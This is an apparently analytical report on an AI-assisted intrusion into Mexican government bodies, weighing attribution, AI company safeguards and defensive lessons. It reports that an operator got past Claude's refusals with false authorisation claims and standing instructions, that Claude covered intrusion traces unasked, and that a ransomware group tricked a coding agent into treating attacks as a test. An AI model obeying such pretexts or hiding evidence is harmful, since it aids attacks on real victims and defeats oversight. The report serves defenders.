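The second link depends mostly on the server that Oasis Security examined, which held a certificate from the CL-CRI-1131 activity on February 27. Hosting companies sometimes reassign a former customer's address to a new customer. It would be quite a coincidence if the new customer was also attacking Mexican institutions, but two criminals could have shared or traded the server. Unit 42 doesn't claim that the same person was responsible for both campaigns.

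Similar methods in other attacks do little to identify the operator. Trend Micro found a second AI-assisted campaign, against financial organisations in Brazil, that used many of the same tools and very similar tactics. It first thought the two might be related, but it now treats them as separate because the Brazilian attackers' files were in Portuguese. Attackers who ask AI models for help with similar problems will probably get similar answers, so a resemblance between two AI-assisted attacks is weaker evidence of a common author than a resemblance between two attacks done by hand.

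AI also makes it harder to judge a group from its tools. CloudSEK describes the attackers behind Operation Escaneo as "well-resourced" and "operationally disciplined", partly because they had custom software. Unit 42 sees "a fundamental lack of operational maturity" in the same activity. Unit 42's view of their discipline is more convincing, because CloudSEK found the operation through a directory the attackers had left open on the internet. The custom software may show only that they had access to a good coding model.

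To support its attribution to MexicanMafia, CloudSEK lists eleven incidents from 2024 that it associates with the group. They include attacks on Mexico City's government and the disclosure of flaws in the tax authority's website. These incidents show that the group was interested in similar targets, but many others were too.

MexicanMafia's past behaviour also doesn't match what is known about the operator. The group advertised stolen data on criminal forums and gave a Mexico City court a 72-hour ultimatum. When the Oaxaca state government denied a breach, the group defaced the government's website as proof. The electoral institute and Jalisco disputed the AI-aided breach in February 2026, but there is no report of the operator responding publicly. A group can change its habits, especially once it finds something more profitable than publicity, but the difference counts against the link.

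CloudSEK notes that the breach in Gambit's report "was not attributed to Mexican Mafia". It says with high confidence that the attackers it studied were "following the same footsteps". That confidence applies to a resemblance between two campaigns, which could come from an imitator as easily as from the same person. Even if the second and third links in the table were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, the chance that both were right would be 36%.

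## How did Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards respond?

Claude refused some of the operator's requests throughout the campaign but carried out enough of the others for the attack to succeed. Anthropic has admitted that the operator got past Claude's safeguards. OpenAI said in February that its tools had refused the operator's prohibited requests, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of reports GPT-4.1 wrote. Both companies banned the operator's accounts, apparently only after Gambit contacted them.

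AI companies train their models to refuse requests that look harmful. They can also monitor users and ban them. A refusal blocks only one request, so the user can try again unless the company bans them.

### What Claude refused

The best-documented refusal came when the operator asked Claude to test the tax authority's systems and added rules about hiding the activity. According to a transcript quoted by Claims Journal, Claude replied, "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags." It added that people doing legitimate security work need to document their actions.

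The operator got past the refusals with false claims of authorisation and standing instructions. This took about 40 minutes, according to Gambit Security's first post on the breach, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026).

Claude later did some of what it had objected to. Check Point Research reported that Claude covered traces of the intrusion on the civil registry server without being specifically asked. Claude could recognise the warning sign, but a false explanation outweighed it.

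Live Science quotes Gambit's Eyal Sela as saying that "throughout the campaign" Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write particular tools. Trend Micro found that Claude often refused when a prompt named a government body as the target, but complied after repeated attempts.

Anthropic's representative said Claude refused "occasionally", while Trend Micro said "frequently". They could both be right, since Trend Micro was describing only the prompts that named a government target, in conversations from the first nine days. Nobody has published a count of refusals, but even if Claude had refused one prompt in ten, it would still have complied with nearly a thousand.

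Asking for evidence of authorisation is sensible, but Claude couldn't check the answer with the agency concerned. A refusal didn't necessarily carry over to the next session, because the operator controlled the notes that linked sessions.

Anthropic was in a better position to see the pattern than Claude was in any single session. Monitoring ought to catch a user who asks for help deleting logs, is refused, and then runs thousands of commands on government networks. There is no public sign that the early refusals led anyone at Anthropic to look at the account.

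The refusals slowed the operator and may have kept some tools from ever being written. But no published account describes a victim that escaped because of a refusal. At Monterrey's water utility, a good password kept the operator out of the industrial systems.

### What the companies said

The operator kept trying to get around Claude's safeguards until a "jailbreak" succeeded. Anthropic's representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. The representative added that Anthropic feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its latest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse. A probe is a small detector that monitors a model's internal activity for signs of a particular kind of harmful work.

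Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, when most of the campaign was already over. In response to the breach, the company mentioned its new probes, which were a real change, but it didn't say whether they would have caught this operator or which model the operator had used.

OpenAI said in an emailed statement that the hacker had tried to use its models in ways the company prohibits, and that its tools had refused to comply. It said it had banned the accounts and valued "the outreach from Gambit Security". The statement, as Claims Journal reported it, doesn't mention any change to OpenAI's safeguards.

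Both companies referred to "accounts" in the plural, which doesn't show how many people were involved. But Gambit Security wrote in its first post that "a small group of individuals" was behind the breach, which is probably where Live Science got the phrase.

### OpenAI's refusals and GPT-4.1's reports

OpenAI's statement suggests that its safeguards worked, but Gambit counted 2,597 structured reports, which suggests that GPT-4.1 did what the operator wanted thousands of times. There are a few ways both could be true.

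OpenAI's tools may have refused some kinds of request from the operator and answered others. OpenAI said only that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules, which is consistent with this. The February news story also described the operator asking for advice on moving through networks and avoiding detection, which a model is more likely to refuse than a request to summarise a server's settings.

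The analysis may also not have looked prohibited, since a company checking its own servers could send a model much the same data. This explanation has the best evidence because OpenAI largely gave it in May, when it called this type of analysis "inherently dual use".

Anthropic described a similar gap in Claude's safeguards in its September 2026 report on misuse. Anthropic says two Iranian surveillance units asked Claude for help. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests to build the software that the surveillance depended on. Such requests can look like ordinary engineering when the harm depends on who is asking and why.

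The dual-use explanation is weaker for some of what Gambit described. If GPT-4.1 wrote the "ready-to-execute plans" that Curtis Simpson mentioned, it did more than summarise settings, and OpenAI's account would seem too favourable to the company. Even then, a refusal wouldn't have been certain, because legitimate security testers also ask for plans like these. The text of a few reports, with the passwords removed, would help settle whether GPT-4.1 wrote such plans.

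The operator could also have sent the refused requests from one account and the server analysis from another, or through a stolen API key. Nothing published supports this for the Mexican breach, but attackers do use stolen keys. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on them.

It is also possible that OpenAI hadn't found the API activity when it made its February statement, which mentioned only refusals. It acknowledged the analysis in May, after Gambit had published its full report. But the company could have known about the API activity in February and chosen not to mention it.

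OpenAI does catch misuse through its API. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its February threat report, describes banning an API customer and a group of ChatGPT accounts over a romance scam in Cambodia. The scammers had automated part of their work through the API, much as the operator in the Mexican breach automated the server analysis.

Most likely, OpenAI's tools refused some openly hostile requests, and GPT-4.1 answered thousands that looked routine. If so, OpenAI's February statement was narrowly true but misleading. Using GPT-4.1 to help break into a government network violated OpenAI's rules however innocent each request looked, as Live Science also notes. The statement is true only if OpenAI counted just the requests that its tools could recognise as violations.

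### Did either company notice before Gambit?

Probably neither company found the activity before Gambit did. Anthropic said it had investigated "Gambit's claims", which implies that Gambit came first. OpenAI said it had "identified" the operator's attempts, which could mean that it noticed them earlier or that it searched its records after Gambit got in touch. Neither company said it had found the activity on its own, although each would have had good reason to say so if it had.

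Anthropic usually does take credit for its own discoveries, and it also acknowledges tips from outside.

| Case | How Anthropic says it learned of it |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025 | Its own detection, in mid-September 2025 |
| A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Its own detection |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner |
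| Fake grassroots political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI |
| The Mexican breach | It investigated Gambit's claims, with no mention of earlier detection |

The Mexican campaign would have been harder to spot by volume alone than GTG-1002, because its much slower pace would look normal for a programmer using Claude Code. To catch it, Anthropic would have had to recognise what the commands were for, and the refusals were probably the clearest clue it had.

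Neither company has said when it imposed the bans. Anthropic's claim to have "disrupted the activity" suggests that the operator was still using Claude when the company acted. The campaign ended in mid-February, so the bans may have ended it. If so, they were a partial success, but they came about seven weeks into the campaign, and because another company happened to find the operator's files.

Anthropic has added nothing about the case in its regular threat reports. The September report, its first since November 2025, covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that matches the timing of the Mexican breach. None of the case studies in the report's section on cyber operations describes the breach. Anthropic said it had chosen the "most notable and novel" cases, and the breach was both by most standards. Anthropic may have left it out because Gambit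 had already covered it at length, but a case study could have given Anthropic's own figures for the refusals and the date its systems first flagged an account, if they ever did.

OpenAI's February threat report doesn't include the breach either. This is less surprising, because its case studies cover scams, influence operations and one set of suspicious approaches to people in the United States. OpenAI may also have finished the report before it heard from Gambit.

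### Have the companies compared notes?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have shared information about this operator. In the Kenyan case, however, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier misuse, and Anthropic then found and removed the same operation on Claude.

A similar tip could have helped in Mexico. If OpenAI had noticed a customer sending passwords and settings from hundreds of government servers and told Anthropic, Anthropic could have looked for the same person among its own users. A tip from Anthropic to OpenAI might have stopped the server analysis. OpenAI knew of the general problem by February, when it wrote that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work and gave a Chinese influence operator as an example.

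A refusal can achieve little when the user has other options. OpenAI says its model refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help.

### What the bans left in place

A ban ended the operator's access to Claude and GPT-4.1, at least through those accounts. It didn't remove hidden programs from the victims' networks or delete the stolen records, and the operator could keep using the hundreds of scripts Claude had already written. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in a case from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Banning the consultant stopped further design work but didn't affect the finished platform.

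Getting a new account isn't very hard. Anthropic's September report describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts, one after another, to produce fake news.

AI-assisted attacks on Mexican organisations continued after the bans. Unit 42 found that the attackers in the April intrusion ran NextChat, a free program that gives access to many models through one interface and keeps the prompts on the user's own server. An attacker using such a program who loses one provider can switch to another with few other changes. Unit 42 hasn't established that these attackers included the operator from the earlier breach, so the April intrusion isn't evidence that the bans failed against that person.

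### Safeguards since February

Criminals and spies kept using Claude for hacking after Anthropic introduced the probes. The cases in the September report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but Anthropic doesn't say which versions, so it is impossible to tell whether the probes in Opus 4.6 failed or the attackers used models without them.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. This finding is encouraging, but it covers only misuse Anthropic detected, and attackers who were succeeding with the older models had less reason to try the new ones.

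The September report also describes a failure similar to the one in Mexico. In a group of Chinese surveillance cases, Claude correctly refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another case it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and that it was using the findings to improve them.

Outsiders can't measure the improvement. Martin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic gave no overall figures for how much misuse it detects. Even those figures wouldn't show how much it misses, which matters more in a case like Mexico's. Martin also found Anthropic's case studies more detailed than OpenAI's, and they include technical traces that other defenders can search for.

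Some business customers don't want an AI company to keep their data, but a company that keeps nothing can't review old conversations when somebody like Gambit reports an attack. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The monitoring matters more for these customers because the company may be unable to find later what the monitoring missed.

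In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place", and on how they test them. He proposed legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators under a plan that gives them much the same access as employees. They could in principle see what the threat reports leave out, including how often Claude's safeguards fail.

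## What did AI change about the attack?

AI probably let the operator work faster, search more servers and handle more kinds of system than one person could alone. It doesn't seem to have supplied new ways to break in. Check Point Research reached much the same conclusion, that the changes were in speed, scale and breadth of knowledge. The evidence for each is uneven, and nobody has measured any of them against an attacker working without AI.

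### Speed

According to Gambit's first post, Claude was running code on a server at SAT, Mexico's tax authority, about 40 minutes after it first refused to help. This figure better measures how long Claude's objections lasted than how long it takes to break into SAT. It includes time the operator spent arguing with Claude, which an attacker without AI wouldn't have needed to do. It also leaves out the operator's earlier preparation, which began in November and may have included finding the weak server with a scanner.

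The log of eight script edits in seven minutes is better evidence, because few programmers could keep up that pace. But someone who knew the target system well might have needed only two or three versions, so the log doesn't show how much time Claude saved overall.

Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours. Its main example is the program for controlling compromised machines, which became fully usable within two days. Dragos based the estimate on its experience of how long such work normally takes, and its analysts are in a good position to judge. Downloading a ready-made program of this kind would have been faster, but security software was less likely to recognise the operator's custom one.

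Trend Micro found that the operator compromised six government bodies in the first nine days of the campaign. A skilled person with a good scanner could probably do that without AI if the victims were badly defended, but exploring each network at the same time would make it much harder.

### Volume

An analyst who spent an hour reviewing the settings, saved passwords and running programs on each of SAT's 305 servers would need 305 hours. Over seven weeks, that is about 44 hours a week, which is a full-time job, and the operator was also attacking eight other victims. At two hours per server, the work would have been too much for one person.

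A sensible attacker wouldn't read everything, however. A simple search script can pull every line containing the word "password" out of thousands of files in seconds, and attackers were using such scripts long before language models. A script like that would miss a password stored under an unusual name, and it couldn't identify which of 200 passwords opened something valuable. A fair comparison would therefore set GPT-4.1's reports against the output of an ordinary search script, and nobody has published that comparison.

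Reading all of GPT-4.1's reports could also have taken the operator more than 200 hours, so most of the time saved would have come from using the scores to skip most of the reports, if the scores were accurate enough.

Dragos also found that the operator copied data out of several systems at once. A running script can copy data without further help from AI, so AI helped here mostly by writing the scripts quickly. That still matters to someone working alone, who can start a large download at one agency and then turn to another.

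### Knowledge

The nine bodies used many kinds of system, including databases, email, virtual servers and directories of user accounts. Few people know all of these well. The operator could ask Claude about an unfamiliar system and get an answer suited to that machine.

Many of the techniques were public, so an experienced attacker could have looked up most of those answers. Much of the benefit of getting them from Claude was therefore speed, since looking them up would have taken an evening of reading.

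People can look something up only if they know what to look for. Claude therefore added real knowledge when it recognized the industrial server in Monterrey, although the operator got nothing from it.

Check Point Research says that expertise on demand from AI "lowers the entry requirement" for attacks that combine several methods. The Mexican breach is weak evidence for this, because the operator probably already had some hacking experience. A breach of a government network by someone with no hacking experience would be better evidence.

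### The missing comparison

Check Point Research describes "one operator reaching the operational footprint of an advanced team", and Gambit similarly calls AI "the operational team". These are the researchers' estimates of how many people the work would have taken without AI. Neither firm says how many people it means or reports timing a team on the same networks.

The ideal comparison would be the same operator attacking the same agencies without AI. Earlier attacks are a poor substitute, but they show that Mexican institutions were vulnerable before attackers had coding agents. The eleven incidents that CloudSEK links to MexicanMafia happened in 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Attackers therefore didn't need AI to break into Mexican government systems in general, though one person may have needed it to break into nine government bodies in seven weeks.

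There is slightly better evidence on what Claude could have done without the operator. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, completed 16 steps on average. The operator must have mostly used older models, because Opus 4.6 came out late in the campaign. If those models were no better, Claude alone would typically have got about halfway through an attack like this one. The operator's corrections and choice of targets therefore probably mattered a lot, unless the Mexican networks were even easier to attack than the simulated one.

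There is also no comparison between using two AI systems and using one. Claude could read server settings too, so the gain from adding GPT-4.1 may have been small. Someone could test this safely by giving similarly skilled security testers copies of the same network. One group would use no AI, another Claude Code, and a third Claude Code with an automated second model. The time each group took to reach the same data would be a better measure of what AI changed than any count of commands from the real attack.

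### Where the attack failed

Gambit had a strong incentive to emphasize AI's role, but it also said the victims could have addressed the weaknesses through ordinary measures: patching, changing credentials, separating networks and monitoring endpoints (individual computers and servers).

Trend Micro's findings support this. In some cases the operator got into a victim's system but no further, because Claude couldn't find a route to other machines. Trend Micro attributes these failures to the victims' strong security settings. Elsewhere, Claude tried to gain more control by exploiting well-known flaws, including two that software makers had fixed in 2016 and 2022. Neither exploit would have worked on an up-to-date server.

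Trend Micro doesn't give the number of failures, so it is hard to say how much protection good settings provided. Some of the victims may also look better defended than they were. An operator with access to several other networks had little reason to persist with a difficult one, and a more patient attacker might have succeeded.

The measures are ordinary but difficult to apply everywhere. An agency that patches 304 of its 305 servers still has one weak server, which an attacker in the past might never have noticed. Trend Micro warns that AI lets attackers find and exploit small oversights quickly. The operator's methods were familiar, but AI made it more likely that a single lapse would matter.

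### Did the victims' defences notice anything?

The victims' own controls exposed none of the operations in Check Point Research's digest. Check Point concluded that this was because AI-run commands look enough like skilled human activity "to evade current behavioral controls", which are systems that monitor a network for suspicious actions.

Even if no victim in Check Point's digest noticed anything, that is weak evidence about AI-assisted attacks in general. Researchers know that AI carried out these attacks because they found chat logs or because an AI company looked at its own records. A victim that catches an intruder sees commands and network traffic, so it could stop an AI-assisted attack on the first day without realising that AI was involved. That attack would never appear in a digest like Check Point's.

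The explanation is also less certain than the observation. The Mexican agencies may have missed the attack because nobody was monitoring their systems, in which case it made no difference whether the commands resembled a human's. Nobody outside the agencies knows what monitoring they had.

More recently, however, Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in a November assessment that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving AI hacking frameworks, programs that let a model run an attack by itself (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC described these frameworks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier.

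The two assessments concern different tools. A framework that tries every approach it can generate leaves more traces than a person who stops Claude whenever it wastes time, so the Mexican operator may have been harder to spot than the attackers the NCSC described. Still, two rounds of automated password guessing at a single login page, as in Monterrey, should trigger an alert in any organisation that checks for failed logins.

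### The Aurora ransomware group

In August 2026 Gambit described another group that had used a commercial coding agent inside its victims' networks. The group, Aurora or Aur0ra, deploys ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, Aurora ran Claude Sonnet through Cursor Agent, the agent built into the Cursor code editor, against ten victims between April 8 and May 26.

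The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) reports that the operators used the AI agent after they had credentials or an existing route in. The agent's work then included scanning networks and trying to gain further access. CovertSwarm had suspected a similar division of labour in Mexico, with people providing the entry and AI doing much of the work that followed.

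The agent also failed at some of its tasks, as Infosecurity Magazine notes. This may explain why accounts differ on the number of victims. Meduza's *Russian-speaking hackers breached seven companies by tricking the AI agent in Cursor* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story on Gambit's findings, says the group broke into seven companies. The operators probably used the agent on ten targets and succeeded at seven, though the other three could also be targets that weren't companies.

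Meduza says that the hackers tricked the agent into treating the attacks as a test. The Mexican operator had told the same lie. Anthropic had said in February that it was feeding examples of malicious activity back into Claude, but the lie still worked in April, at least on the version of Sonnet that Aurora was using.

Aurora is also the closest case to the Mexican method with one AI system instead of two. None of these accounts mentions a second model reading data in bulk, and the group still got into several companies in about seven weeks. The comparison is rough, since Aurora's operators started with working access and wanted ransoms, while the Mexican operator wanted government records.

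The group didn't stop after Gambit's report, or at least it used AI tools other than Cursor. In November, *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) described the group giving stolen credentials to AI agents and letting them try to gain access to an account that controls the whole network.

### An AI with nobody supervising it

The Mexican operator would not have needed most of the prompts if Claude could have carried out an intrusion alone. By the end of 2026, the best models could do so, at least in a test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

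The network, called Zero Energy, was much harder than The Last Ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen in its test networks before.

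AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so no one had to work around refusals. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and there were no defenders to cut them off. AISI had also written in July that its test networks imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. If that was still true of Zero Energy, the models could set off any number of alerts without being penalized.

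| Case | What people did | Who was defending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican breach, December to February | Typed a prompt for about every five commands | Real agencies, with unknown monitoring | At least nine bodies breached |
| Aurora, April to May | Supplied a way in and gave the agent tasks | Real companies | Ten targets; seven companies breached, according to Meduza |
| Online retailers, September | Left the agents almost unattended | Real companies | At least 27 companies breached in six days, according to Sela |
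| Zero Energy, November | Nothing during the attack | Nobody, but the network was hardened | Success in every completed run |

The Zero Energy result doesn't mean the Mexican operator was unnecessary. It involved another company's models, which came out many months later, and AISI's own test in April suggests that Claude was much less capable at the time of the breach. The models also had a defined goal, while the Mexican operator had to decide which agencies to attack, what to steal and how to use it.

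The result weakens one of the more reassuring findings from Mexico, Trend Micro's observation that an AI agent got stuck when a victim's systems were well configured. In Zero Energy, newer models found ways through a network that security professionals had tried to secure. The models still needed weaknesses to exploit, but they found ones that the network's builders had missed, which is harder than trying a flaw fixed in 2016.

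These models still couldn't beat some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested that model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17% of the hard ones, so the models were improving quickly.

Criminals can't buy these models with the safeguards removed, but they may soon have something similar. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which attackers can run unmonitored, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, though AISI cautioned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

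### What defenders can do

Most of the security advice predates AI. The NCSC said in November that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Gambit had said much the same about the Mexican breach. Trend Micro recommends timely patching, strict access controls and thorough monitoring.

A week later, the models' success in the Zero Energy test made that advice look less sufficient. The test indicated what might follow the past attacks the NCSC had described. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the day of the results, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the practical advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching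 within hours.

Check Point Research gives a reason for such haste, although its evidence doesn't come from Mexico. Attackers exploited a flaw in a program for running AI models within 12 hours of its disclosure, when no public attack code was available. Check Point Research first says this is "consistent with" attackers building the attack from the text of the security notice, but in its conclusion it presents that explanation as fact. The suspicion is reasonable, and 12 hours is alarming however the attackers did it.

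Detection has to be faster too, but how much faster depends on the attacker. The Mexican campaign lasted seven weeks, and Claude ran only about 100 commands a day on average, so someone reviewing alerts once a day would have had many chances to catch it. In the retail attacks Sela described, the agents usually got in within a day and often within a few hours, so a daily review would often have come too late. Dragos likewise says that industrial operators now have less time between a breach of their office network and an attempt on their equipment.

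Dave Chismon of the NCSC warns that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. A criminal may not care if an agent wipes a retailer's data, as one did in September, but a tax authority can't let a defensive agent shut down its payment system on a false alarm.

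In September there was still no sign that attacks had risen to match the record number of security patches. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts hadn't yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to different things, since attackers can use AI more often without exploiting more of the newly discovered flaws. For an agency with servers like those in Mexico, the old flaws are the more urgent problem, because even a much weaker AI can exploit them.
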